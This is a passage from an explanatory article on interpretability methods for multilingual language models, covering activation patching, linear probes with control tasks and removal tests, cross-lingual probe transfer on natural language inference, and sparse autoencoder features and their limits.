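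Patching also prevented some copying errors. EuroLLM tends to copy French words that are also English words, such as "tour", but with the averaged state it gave "tower" instead. In cases like these, the score rises because the average resolves an ambiguity or prevents a copy, not because the model has become better at expressing the concept. Some of the gain Dumas and colleagues found may have the same cause, since they compared the average with a state from a single German word, which can also be ambiguous.

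More of the mistakes were near misses ("dress" for "skirt", "drink" for "liquor", "arrow" for "archer") than plainly wrong answers. If the averaged vectors were incompatible, you'd expect more unrelated words. Averaging worked less well for rare words, and with French and Spanish input it made results worse for the rarest ones.

Patching can also reduce accuracy. In one condition, Körner and colleagues patched in a state from a prompt that used the same two languages as the target prompt, so only the concept and the examples differed. Accuracy was no better than without a patch and often lower, particularly for languages with little training data. They suspect that some information about the original word remains in the target run.

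### Language and content in factual recall

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* applied the same kind of patch to factual prompts and seems to have found the opposite order. The study used XGLM-7.5B, EuroLLM-9B and mT5, and copied the state at the last token of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. A factual prompt has a subject (France), a relation (the capital of) and an answer (Paris). By choosing prompts that differ in some of these but not in others, the researchers could tell which had reached the last token:

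| English source prompt | Spanish target prompt | Answer | The state already carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es ("the official language of France is") | París | the relation, but not the language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Grecia es ("the capital of Greece is") | Athens | the relation and the language, but not the answer |

(The study's own example for the second row has Germany instead of Greece, but "Berlin" is the same word in English and Spanish, and the researchers counted only answers that are spelled differently.)

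In EuroLLM, patches in the middle layers produced answers like "París" for 42% of the Spanish examples, 62% of the Russian and 71% of the Korean. Patches just before the layers where the model settles on the answer produced answers like "Athens" for 34%, 64% and 76%, respectively. If the language had reached the last token before the relation, some patches should have made the model answer the target prompt's own question in English, with "French" instead of "francés", but this happened in only 3% to 9% of the examples. The last token therefore receives the relation first and the language second. XGLM showed the same order.

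The order varies by architecture. In mT5, an encoder–decoder model, one network processes the whole prompt before a second one generates the answer, and the relation and language arrive at about the same layers. The researchers suggest that this is because every layer of the second network has access to the same finished representation of the prompt, so the network doesn't need to collect the parts at different times.

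Both groups describe their results as opposite, since the language comes first in translation and the relation comes first in factual recall. But a relation corresponds more closely to the instruction to translate than to a concept such as a book or a lemon. All of Dumas and colleagues' main prompts share that instruction, and a patch only traces what differs between two prompts, so their main experiment couldn't have shown when the instruction arrives.

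The steps that translation and factual recall share occur in the same order, with the model determining the output language before the answer. In translation, the output language comes first and then the concept of a book. In factual recall, the relation comes first, then the output language, and then Athens. In both the "limone" and "Athens" results, the language comes from the source prompt and the content from the target.

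The task probably explains some of the remaining difference. A translation prompt names the output language just before the answer and demonstrates it five times, and "translate into Chinese" is hard to separate into a relation and a language. A factual prompt never names its language, so the model has to infer it from the words. But the models also differ, and neither group ran the other's task, so nobody has shown that changing the task alone changes the order.

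### Could the shared concept still be English?

A concept shared across languages can still lean toward one of them. In the invented model from earlier, a negative first coordinate stands for English. If "fleur", "Blume" and "flor" all lead to the state (−1, 3, 4), their average is the same state, so the model could translate it as easily as any one of them. The logit lens would still give "flower" 88% of the probability and 花 12%. The averaging experiment can therefore be evidence against separate concepts for each language, but a model that turned every word into an English-leaning state would give the same result.

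As a control, Körner and colleagues took states from prompts in which the model only has to copy an English word, such as "curtain" to "curtain". If every language passed through English, these states should be the best source for patching. In EuroLLM, they were the best source early in training when the answer was in English. When the answer was in Russian or Chinese, states averaged across other languages, excluding English, did as well or better. This is fairly good evidence that EuroLLM's shared concepts aren't simply English words, although half of its training data was English for the first 90% of training.

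In OLMo-2, by contrast, states from the English prompts generally worked better than the averages, especially early in training. This control covered only English answers, which favours English states, but the gap was much smaller in EuroLLM and Apertus. The training data therefore seems to affect how far the shared concepts lean towards English, as the logit lens comparisons of Llama-2 with LLM-jp also suggest.

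The averaging experiments cover a narrow range of language. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts that are mostly easy to picture, and Körner and colleagues used only nouns, although theirs include abstract ones. All the translation prompts ask for a single word and include five examples of the task. Translation requires a model to separate meaning from language more than writing freely in French does, so these prompts may themselves encourage that separation. Neither group studied concepts that belong to one language. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. The averaging experiment can't test such a concept in its present form because it requires a word for the concept in every source language.

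## What can a linear probe show, within and across languages?

Patching and Patchscopes depend on the words a model generates. A linear probe needs only hidden states with known labels, so it can test for properties that rarely appear as words in the output, such as whether a noun is plural, whether one sentence follows from another, or what language a text is in.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the states after layer 15 distinguish singular nouns from plural ones. She runs the model on several thousand sentences with labelled nouns and saves the layer 15 state at each noun. She then fits a classifier to most of these states:

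> p = softmax( W h + b )

W has one row of weights per label, b has one number per label, and training adjusts both until the correct labels get high probability. The language model doesn't change. Training usually also penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to rely on quirks of a few examples. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences she held back from training. She repeats this at every layer to get a curve of accuracy against depth.

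A linear probe uses almost the same formula as the logit lens. The rows of the probe's matrix are learned from labelled examples and can point in any direction, whereas each row in the lens is fixed and belongs to a vocabulary token.

In the invented model with the words "flower" and 花, the logit lens didn't show the instruction stored in the third coordinate (4 for "answer in Chinese", −4 for "answer in English"), because that coordinate doesn't affect any token's logit. A linear probe trained on states with both instructions could learn the rows (0, 0, 0.5) for "Chinese" and (0, 0, −0.5) for "English". For the state (0, 3, 4), the probe's logits are 2 and −2, which give "Chinese" a probability of 98%.

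### What high accuracy can hide

Because training can pick any direction, a probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. If a classifier can tell which word a state belongs to, it can memorise from its training data that "dogs" is plural and "dog" is singular. Its accuracy would then show only that the state identifies the word.

A probe can also rely on something that merely correlates with the label. In many datasets of sentence pairs, contradictions tend to contain a negation, so a probe that detects "not" will identify many of them without comparing the two sentences.

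Even when a probe decodes exactly the intended property, the model may not use that information. This may have happened with nesting depth in the tiny bracket-closing transformers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To find out how much a probe can simply memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the same kind of probe a second, meaningless task. Each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. For four words, the labels might be:

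| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| dog | noun | verb |
| house | noun | noun |
| runs | verb | verb |
| eats | verb | noun |

A probe that can only tell nouns from verbs gets all four real labels right. On the control task it gets at most two, because it has to give "dog" and "house" the same answer, and likewise "runs" and "eats". A probe that recognises each word separately can get all four right on both tasks. The difference between the scores is the probe's selectivity:

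> selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Both probes are perfect on the real task, but the first has a selectivity of 50 percentage points and the second 0.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. We can therefore infer much less about the states from the larger probe's accuracy. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

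Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

High selectivity doesn't show that a state encodes the probed property itself, because random labels can't reveal whether the probe relies on a correlated property. A probe that finds contradictions by detecting the word "not" would also fail on random labels, so it would look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the state encodes the property itself.

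A probe's control has to match the shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so that only position could help predict them. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

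Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with prompts and reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the study, which contradicted the study's other tests. The researchers attribute the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that the states contain nothing that helps predict random labels. States often identify the word, which makes it easy to look up the random label assigned to that word.

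### Removing the information

Neither accuracy nor selectivity shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for such use by deleting the information and measuring the effect on the model's own task. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used from every state, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always choosing the most common label.

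The model was BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. With its final states intact, it identified the word at each position about 94% of the time. The table gives percentages, and the last column is a control in which the researchers removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
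| Part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Part of speech clearly matters here, since removing it lowers performance by 32 points, while random removal lowers it by less than 5. A probe can also decode the start of a phrase, but removing that information does no harm. BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. We can conclude little from the result for grammatical relations, because the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random does almost as much harm.

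Deleting a property can also delete whatever correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the part-of-speech labels back to the altered model and retrained its output step. Word accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the missing labels were enough to account for the drop in accuracy.

Researchers often take a shortcut and delete only the single direction ŵ that one probe found:

> h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

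*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why deleting the direction a probe reads, then rerunning the probe or the model, doesn't test whether the information has been removed. Suppose a state stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it also reads the first copy and stays the same if it reads the second, but the information remains in both cases.

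The same thing happens in trained networks. In a small transformer trained to report nesting depth, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by almost a third, yet a refitted probe still scored 100%. Finding no effect after a deletion can mislead in the same way. When Jiang repeated the removal until linear probes failed, states that had looked irrelevant turned out to matter a great deal. Two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% when random directions were removed. These are mostly artificial tasks such as counting brackets, but refitting a probe after a deletion is a simple check that works on any model.

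Removal tests of this kind erase only what a linear probe can find, so a model could still use information it stores in a more complicated form. Their results also don't support choosing a layer by probe accuracy, because in every pretrained model Jiang studied, the property was most readable at a different layer from the one where deleting it did the most damage.

### Word identity and inflection in six languages

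Most early probing studies used English and models like BERT. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, covered 25 models and six languages: English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They trained probes to predict the lemma (dictionary form) of a word in a sentence, such as "walk" for both "walk" and "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. When the tokeniser split a word, they used the hidden state at its last token.

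Linear probes predicted the lemma best in the first layers, with 80% to 100% accuracy, and accuracy then declined steadily. The drop was steepest for Turkish, from 95% to 25%, while Russian stayed at 60% to 80%. Accuracy for inflection remained at 90% or above at nearly every layer in most of the languages, and at 85% to 92% in Turkish, where a single word can carry many suffixes. One plausible reason for the difference is that late states mainly serve to predict the next word. The exact identity of the current word matters less for that than its grammatical form, which limits what can follow.

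The control tasks gave selectivities of 40 to 60 points for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas. Li and Subramani conclude that the models learn general rules for inflection but memorise lemmas. The near-zero selectivity doesn't show that the models memorise lemmas, because it would appear however they stored their words. Lemmas and random control labels are both tied to particular words, so a probe has to solve almost the same problem in both tasks.

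The study also reports that lemma information becomes harder to read linearly in later layers. The evidence for this outside English is mixed. The study reports in one place that nonlinear probes outperform linear ones in every language, but in another that they score 20 to 50 points lower on lemmas. The nonlinear probe had only 64 hidden units for thousands of possible lemmas, which may be why it scored lower.

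The multilingual part of the study uses far fewer models than the English part, only Qwen2.5, mT5 and the Goldfish models, which are small models with identical designs, each trained on a single language. The Goldfish models make the comparison between languages cleaner, but they also show that matching curves don't establish a shared representation. A model trained only on Turkish and one trained only on German can't share a representation, yet their curves have the same general shape. Testing for a shared representation requires training a probe on one language and applying it to another within the same model. Li and Subramani trained and tested in the same language, so their results leave open whether "plural" has the same direction in German as in Russian.

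### Identifying the language at each layer

A linear probe can usually identify the input language from any layer of Llama 3.2 1B, which suggests that the middle layers don't work only with concepts common to all languages. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested about 200 languages with 5,000 sentences each. They averaged the states over all the tokens of a sentence and trained a logistic regression at each of the 16 layers. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that language that are correct, was 0.91 after the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Guessing would score about 0.005.

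Surface features of the text explain some of this. Thai, the only language in the dataset written in Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several other languages, scored about 0.76. Averaging over tokens also lets the probe detect common words such as "und" or "que". Since the score was highest after the first layer, where the states are still close to the original embeddings, the probe may be detecting vocabulary at every layer.

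Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the words the same. They collected 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before each string and averaged only the states of the original string. Its tokens never change, so any difference must come from attention to the preceding sentence. They then compared these states with the average state for each language. The preceding sentence moved the states, most of all when it was French, and moved them less in the first and last layers than in between. This experiment doesn't use a probe, but it is better evidence than the 0.88 is that the middle layers carry information about language.

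Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify a sentence's language using only the state at its last token. They covered all 268 layers of six models, with sentences in English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. They report an average accuracy of 99.8%, but the averages in their results table range from 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The lowest accuracy is 59%, for Chinese in the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B. Language is therefore easy to decode in most of these models, though less uniformly than one would expect from the 99.8% average.

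Accuracy rises by 76 points between the embeddings and the output of the first layer. Kim and Lee suggest that the transformer architecture itself separates languages at this stage. A simpler explanation is that the last token's embedding contains no information about the rest of the sentence, and attention can add that information in the first layer.

In all these tests, the label is the language of the input. A French sentence usually continues in French, so a probe trained on these labels could be detecting the language of the text so far or of the text to come. Translation prompts could separate the two. A researcher would label the state at the end of each prompt with the target language, then test the probe on pairs of languages that were not combined in its training data.

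The closest evidence on output language comes from an intervention. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used transcoders, networks that imitate a model's layers with only a few active components at a time. It found components in the late layers that respond to most tokens of one language. Switching these off and adding those of another language moved the second language's word up the ranking of next tokens. Early-layer components for output language were less reliable and appeared only in particular contexts, such as after an opening quotation mark.

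### Inference in four languages

In his Leiden bachelor's thesis, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) applied probes across languages. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress" follows from "A woman is wearing an Egyptian hat on her head".

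The data were 9,840 sentence pairs in English and their translations into Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. He compared Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers tried to exclude everything except English from its training data, with the smaller Tiny Aya Global, trained on all four languages. The prompt asked the model for a one-word answer, and the probe read the state at the prompt's last token. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the three possible answers, with the probes trained and tested on the final layer in the same language:

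| Language | Olmo's own answers | Olmo probe | Aya's own answers | Aya probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Dutch | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Japanese | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

In the Japanese row, Olmo's own answers score below the 0.26 that a model would get by always answering "neither". Olmo's states evidently distinguish the three cases in Japanese, even though the model can't use this distinction to produce the right word. But the comparison favours the probe, because it learned how this dataset uses its labels from 4,439 labelled pairs and didn't have to write its answers in Japanese.

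For the control task, Ramos Fernandez gave every noun a random label and gave each pair the label of its first noun. In both models, selectivity was negative in the early layers, about −0.2 in Olmo, because a probe can identify the noun from those states better than it can distinguish the three answers. Selectivity became positive around layers 10 to 12. By Olmo's last layer, it had reached 0.26 for English, 0.22 for Spanish, 0.16 for Dutch and 0.14 for Japanese. In Aya, it settled at 0.14 to 0.16 for all four languages.

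This control doesn't rule out the shortcuts that matter most for the task. In English, the two sentences share 61% of their words on average when one follows from the other, 66% when they contradict each other, and 36% when they do neither. A probe could therefore separate the unrelated pairs from the rest by word overlap alone. Shuffling labels among pairs with similar overlap, as the study of written reasoning did with position, would show how much overlap contributes to the probe's accuracy.

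He then trained probes in one language and tested them in another. In Olmo, transfer was poor in the early layers and generally best in the middle ones. Spanish and Dutch probes worked on each other's language and on English. English probes worked well on Spanish but less well on Dutch. Japanese probes did well on the other languages in the middle layers, but probes trained on the other languages did badly on Japanese in every layer.

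Ramos Fernandez suggests that English, Spanish and Dutch probes partly rely on features those languages share but Japanese lacks, such as related words in the same alphabet. A Japanese probe can't use these and would have to rely on what all four languages share. The Japanese labels also come from a new round of annotation and agree with the English ones on only 87% of pairs. This disagreement lowers the highest possible scores, but it doesn't obviously explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other.

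### When direct transfer fails

Aya's results for direct transfer look worse than Olmo's, despite Aya's multilingual training. Its scores varied erratically from layer to layer and were often lower than the score for always giving the most common answer. Two passes over the training pairs in the new language removed most of the problem and barely changed the probes' weights. The cosine between the old and new weights was at least 0.998, an angle of less than four degrees.

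A constant offset between languages could produce this. Suppose the same direction carries the answer in English and Spanish. Along it, English states lie at 2 when the second sentence follows and at 0 when it doesn't, and Spanish states lie at 4 and 2:

| Probe | English, follows | English, doesn't | Spanish, follows | Spanish, doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 1 | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
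| Boundary at 3 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

A probe trained on English puts its boundary at 1 and labels every Spanish pair "follows". Moving the boundary to 3 corrects the labels without changing the probe's direction. Dumas and colleagues describe a state as a concept part plus a language part, which would produce such an offset between languages. Failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two languages use different directions, unless the researcher has first subtracted each language's average state.

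In this simple case, though, the corrected probe would fail on English, whereas Ramos Fernandez found that the retrained probes worked almost as well as before on their original language. Retraining must therefore do something subtler than shift one boundary. It may tilt the probe slightly so that the probe ignores a direction in which the languages differ.

He also trained a separate probe in each language and compared their weights. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity reached 0.7 to 0.8 for pairs among English, Spanish and Dutch, and about 0.6 for pairs with Japanese. In Olmo, the control probes stayed below 0.2, so the similarity isn't just what any two probes would show. But he trained all the probes on translations of the same sentences, so they may have learned the same chance patterns in that sample. Training each language's probe on different sentences would be a stronger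 test.

### What successful transfer supports

When a probe transfers, the same direction separates the labels in both languages. This is evidence of something shared, and results from the Goldfish models show that similar accuracy curves can't provide such evidence. It is less clear what the direction represents. If contradictions contain negations in every translation, a shared direction for negation would transfer just as well as a shared direction for contradiction.

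A shared direction also doesn't show that the model's computation is neutral between languages, because, as with the averaged concepts, a model that first turned every input into English would have one too. Nor is it evidence that the model works in English when a probe trained on English transfers to other languages, since the probe could transfer just as well in a model that never favoured English. In Olmo, English-trained probes weren't the most dependable, although the model's training was almost entirely in English.

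Transfer across languages also does not show that the model uses the shared direction. None of these multilingual probing studies deleted that direction and measured the effect on the model's answers. Li and Subramani changed hidden states with steering vectors for inflection, but they measured the effect on their probes' predictions, not on the model's generated text. A convincing test would remove the direction found in one language, check with a refitted probe that it was also gone from the other languages, and then measure whether the model's answers got worse in all of them.

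The result for inference may not extend to other properties. Truth, grammatical number or a model's tendency to refuse a request could have directions that transfer better or worse. Ramos Fernandez cites related work by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who probed for whether a question lies within a model's knowledge. They found this information in the middle to upper layers. They also found that the differences between languages had a linear structure, which is at least compatible with an offset.

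### French in the probe, English in the lens

Probes can identify the input language at layers where the logit lens shows English words. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and Lee's probes recognised French sentences 95% of the time, averaged across layers. Trinley and colleagues' logit lens readings of the same model showed English until the final layers, though on a different task.

Both can be right about the same state. In the invented model, let the third coordinate record the language of the input, with 4 for French and −4 for German. Suppose a middle layer produces (−1, 3, 4) for a French text and (−1, 3, −4) for a German one. The lens ignores the third coordinate and gives "flower" 88% in both cases, while a probe that reads only that coordinate separates French from German perfectly.

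The probe shows only that the state still differs according to the language of the text. Even a model that translated everything into English would need to keep a record of the original language to reply in it. The probe's success therefore doesn't refute an English pivot. As Martins and Dunn point out, the English tokens don't show that the model has discarded the French either. They also allow that the middle layers may contain shared concepts.

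Kim and Lee also checked whether their language directions point towards tokens of the same language. They assigned every vocabulary token to the closest of the five directions and measured what share of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 68% for English, 4% for Chinese and under 2% for Spanish, French and German. The direction that identifies French input seems to have little to do with French words, so there is no reason to expect it to make the logit lens show French.

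The percentages are rough because the count relies mainly on accented letters to identify French, Spanish and German, so it misses unaccented words like "fleur". It also doesn't correct for how many tokens each language has in the vocabulary. Chinese matches were about four times as common in the Qwen-based models, which were trained on more Chinese, but a vocabulary with more Chinese tokens would raise the count by itself.

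Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with a nonlinear probe on the same prompts. The probe models each language's states as a cloud of points and assigns a new state to the cloud it most likely belongs to. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, the logit lens output still contained a lot of English, while the probe already favoured the language of the prompt. Because they fitted the clouds to text in each language, a state that keeps traces of its input tends to fall in the cloud for the input's language, whatever word the unembedding matrix would produce from it. They had no independent record of which language the model was using, and they didn't intervene on the states to test whether the model depended on either signal.

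## How does a sparse autoencoder break a hidden state into features?

A linear probe tests only for properties the researcher has labelled. If the researcher doesn't label prompts by the language they request, probing won't reveal that the hidden states encode that language. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from unlabelled states, and the researcher works out afterwards what they represent.

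### Encoder and decoder

An SAE is a small network that a researcher trains on the states from one layer of a model. Its encoder turns a state h into a list of strengths, one for each feature, and its decoder adds up the features at those strengths:

> a = σ( W_enc h + b_enc )
> ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Here a₁ is the strength of the first feature, d₁ is its direction, and ĥ is the rebuilt state. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and allows no negative ones. The constants b_enc and b_dec are learned along with the other parameters.

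In the basic version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

> loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the state. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength, which favours solutions with few active features. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

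The penalty also pulls down strengths that ought to be large, and two popular variants avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets any strength below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of states, so a complicated state can have more active features than a simple one.

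The same method works on other vectors. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) applies it to the rows of the unembedding matrix.

### Two features for one state

Take the invented model's middle state again, (0, 3, 4), with the concept of a flower in the second coordinate and the instruction to answer in Chinese in the third. Suppose an SAE has learned a "flower" feature with direction (0, 1, 0) and an "answer in Chinese" feature with direction (0, 0, 1). Its encoder reads the state along the same two directions, with a constant of 0 for the first and −0.5 for the second:

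> flower: ReLU(3 + 0) = 3
> answer in Chinese: ReLU(4 − 0.5) = 3.5
> ĥ = 3 × (0, 1, 0) + 3.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 3, 3.5)

The error is (0, 0, 0.5), which has a length (norm) of 0.5, and the state has a length of 5. A common measure of quality is the relative fidelity:

> fidelity = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖ = 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9

(A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 and no constant would give the second feature its full strength of 4 and make no error at all.)

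The logits of "flower" and 花 come entirely from the "flower" feature, with no contribution from the "answer in Chinese" feature. The logit lens therefore doesn't reveal the instruction, but the SAE represents it as one of two active features.

A real SAE returns numbered directions and strengths, so someone would have to look at the prompts that activate the feature in the example to name it "answer in Chinese".

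### Why the dictionary is larger than the state

The invented state has three coordinates but would need more than three features. Feature strengths can't be negative, so "answer in English", which points the opposite way, needs its own feature.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is larger than the state mainly because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its states have coordinates. The model can do this by giving concepts directions that aren't quite at right angles. The resulting interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once, and any one sentence contains only a handful of the millions of concepts that may appear in a corpus. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries 32 times as large as the state, which for Gemma-2-2B means 73,728 features for 2,304 coordinates.

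Because the dictionary has more directions than the state has coordinates, the same state can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The sparsity requirement is meant to pick out a meaningful one, but it doesn't guarantee this. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an unlimited dictionary could rebuild every state perfectly with a single active feature, simply by having a separate entry for each state. Nobody would learn anything from such a dictionary.

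### From activating texts to labels

To label a feature, a researcher collects the texts on which it is strongest and looks for what they share. There are too many features to do this by hand, so a language model usually writes the description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a feature from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress. It is active on "Doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do" and on a complaint that a bill contains no action. Its label is criticism of inaction or lack of progress by Congress.

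A second language model then tests the label by using it to predict which new texts activate the feature. The result depends on the choice of texts. Suppose a feature activates strongly on roses and tulips and weakly on perfume and weddings. The label "flowers" would pass a test that used only random texts and texts that strongly activate the feature, even if most of the feature's activations were weak ones that the label doesn't fit.

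Korznikov and colleagues wrote each feature's label from at most 15 of the texts that activate it most strongly, but tested the label on 50 texts that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 that don't. Predictions based on the labels were right 90% of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average of 72% on a similar test with Pythia-160M, where a quarter of the labels scored below 62% and guessing would score 50%. Neither result shows how much of the shortfall comes from weak activations.

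Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other labels are too broad. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at finding the phrase in English sentences, where guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64 and did not respond to the French phrase at all.

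An SAE therefore takes more work to set up than the other methods. The logit lens needs no training, a Patchscope needs a suitable prompt, and a probe needs a few thousand labelled examples and a short training run. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on a single A100 processor, and each SAE covered one layer of one model. The features then have to be labelled. For popular models, researchers can avoid much of this work by downloading ready-made SAEs, such as those in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and the website Neuronpedia offers labels for many of them.

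### What the features leave out

Anything in the error h − ĥ belongs to no feature, so a researcher who studies a state through its features never sees it. *Language Defaults Before Content* measured the relative fidelity of published SAEs at the last token of translation prompts:

| Model | Relative fidelity |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.90–0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45–0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26–0.55 |

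For Llama, the error's length is 45% to 74% of the hidden state's length. The researchers considered this too inaccurate for one of their feature experiments, so they left Llama out of it.

Many studies instead report explained variance, which compares the squared error with how much the states vary. An explained variance of 0.85 is a higher number than Qwen's fidelity, but the two are not directly comparable. If the states average out to zero, 0.85 means that the squared error is 15% of a typical state's squared length. The error is then √0.15, or 39%, as long as the state, which gives a relative fidelity of about 0.61.

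A small error in a rebuilt state can still hurt the model's predictions if it lies along a direction that later layers use. SAEBench therefore also puts the rebuilt states back into the model and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one feature of a smaller dictionary into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, the smaller SAE might have one feature for flowers, while the larger has separate features for roses, tulips and wedding bouquets. None of these features is wrong, but the number of features for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary and is little evidence about the model.

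Feature absorption is harder to notice. It affects concepts that imply one another, such as "pig" and "mammal". Suppose the state for a mammal in general is (1, 0) and the state for a pig is (1, 1). An SAE can rebuild the pig state exactly in two ways:

> mammal + pig: 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), total strength 2
> one combined feature: 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), total strength 1.41

Representing a pig with a single "pig" feature incurs a lower sparsity penalty than using separate "pig" and "mammal" features, so training pushes the SAE toward the single feature. The SAE ends up with a "mammal" feature that responds to every mammal except pigs. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. A feature for French text could have the same kind of gap. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the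 state lacks the concept.

The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs of seven types. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse in every type, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. These train several nested dictionaries at once, so the small inner ones have to represent the general concepts. Matryoshka SAEs scored 30% to 40% better than the other types on absorption and one related test, although they reconstruct states slightly less accurately than the best of the other types. Allowing more active features per state also reduces absorption, but often makes the features harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise.

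### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random weights, which affect the features the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same states in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it in both the encoder and the decoder. The paired SAEs shared only 30% of their 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and 42% of their 32,000 features on Pythia-160M. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

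Some of the features that don't reappear are meaningful. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activations 87% of the time. Its nearest counterpart in the second SAE activated on single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have had no reason to think the model distinguishes such citations.

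TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with a penalty did, and larger dictionaries depended on it more than smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the states but not a list of the features the model uses.

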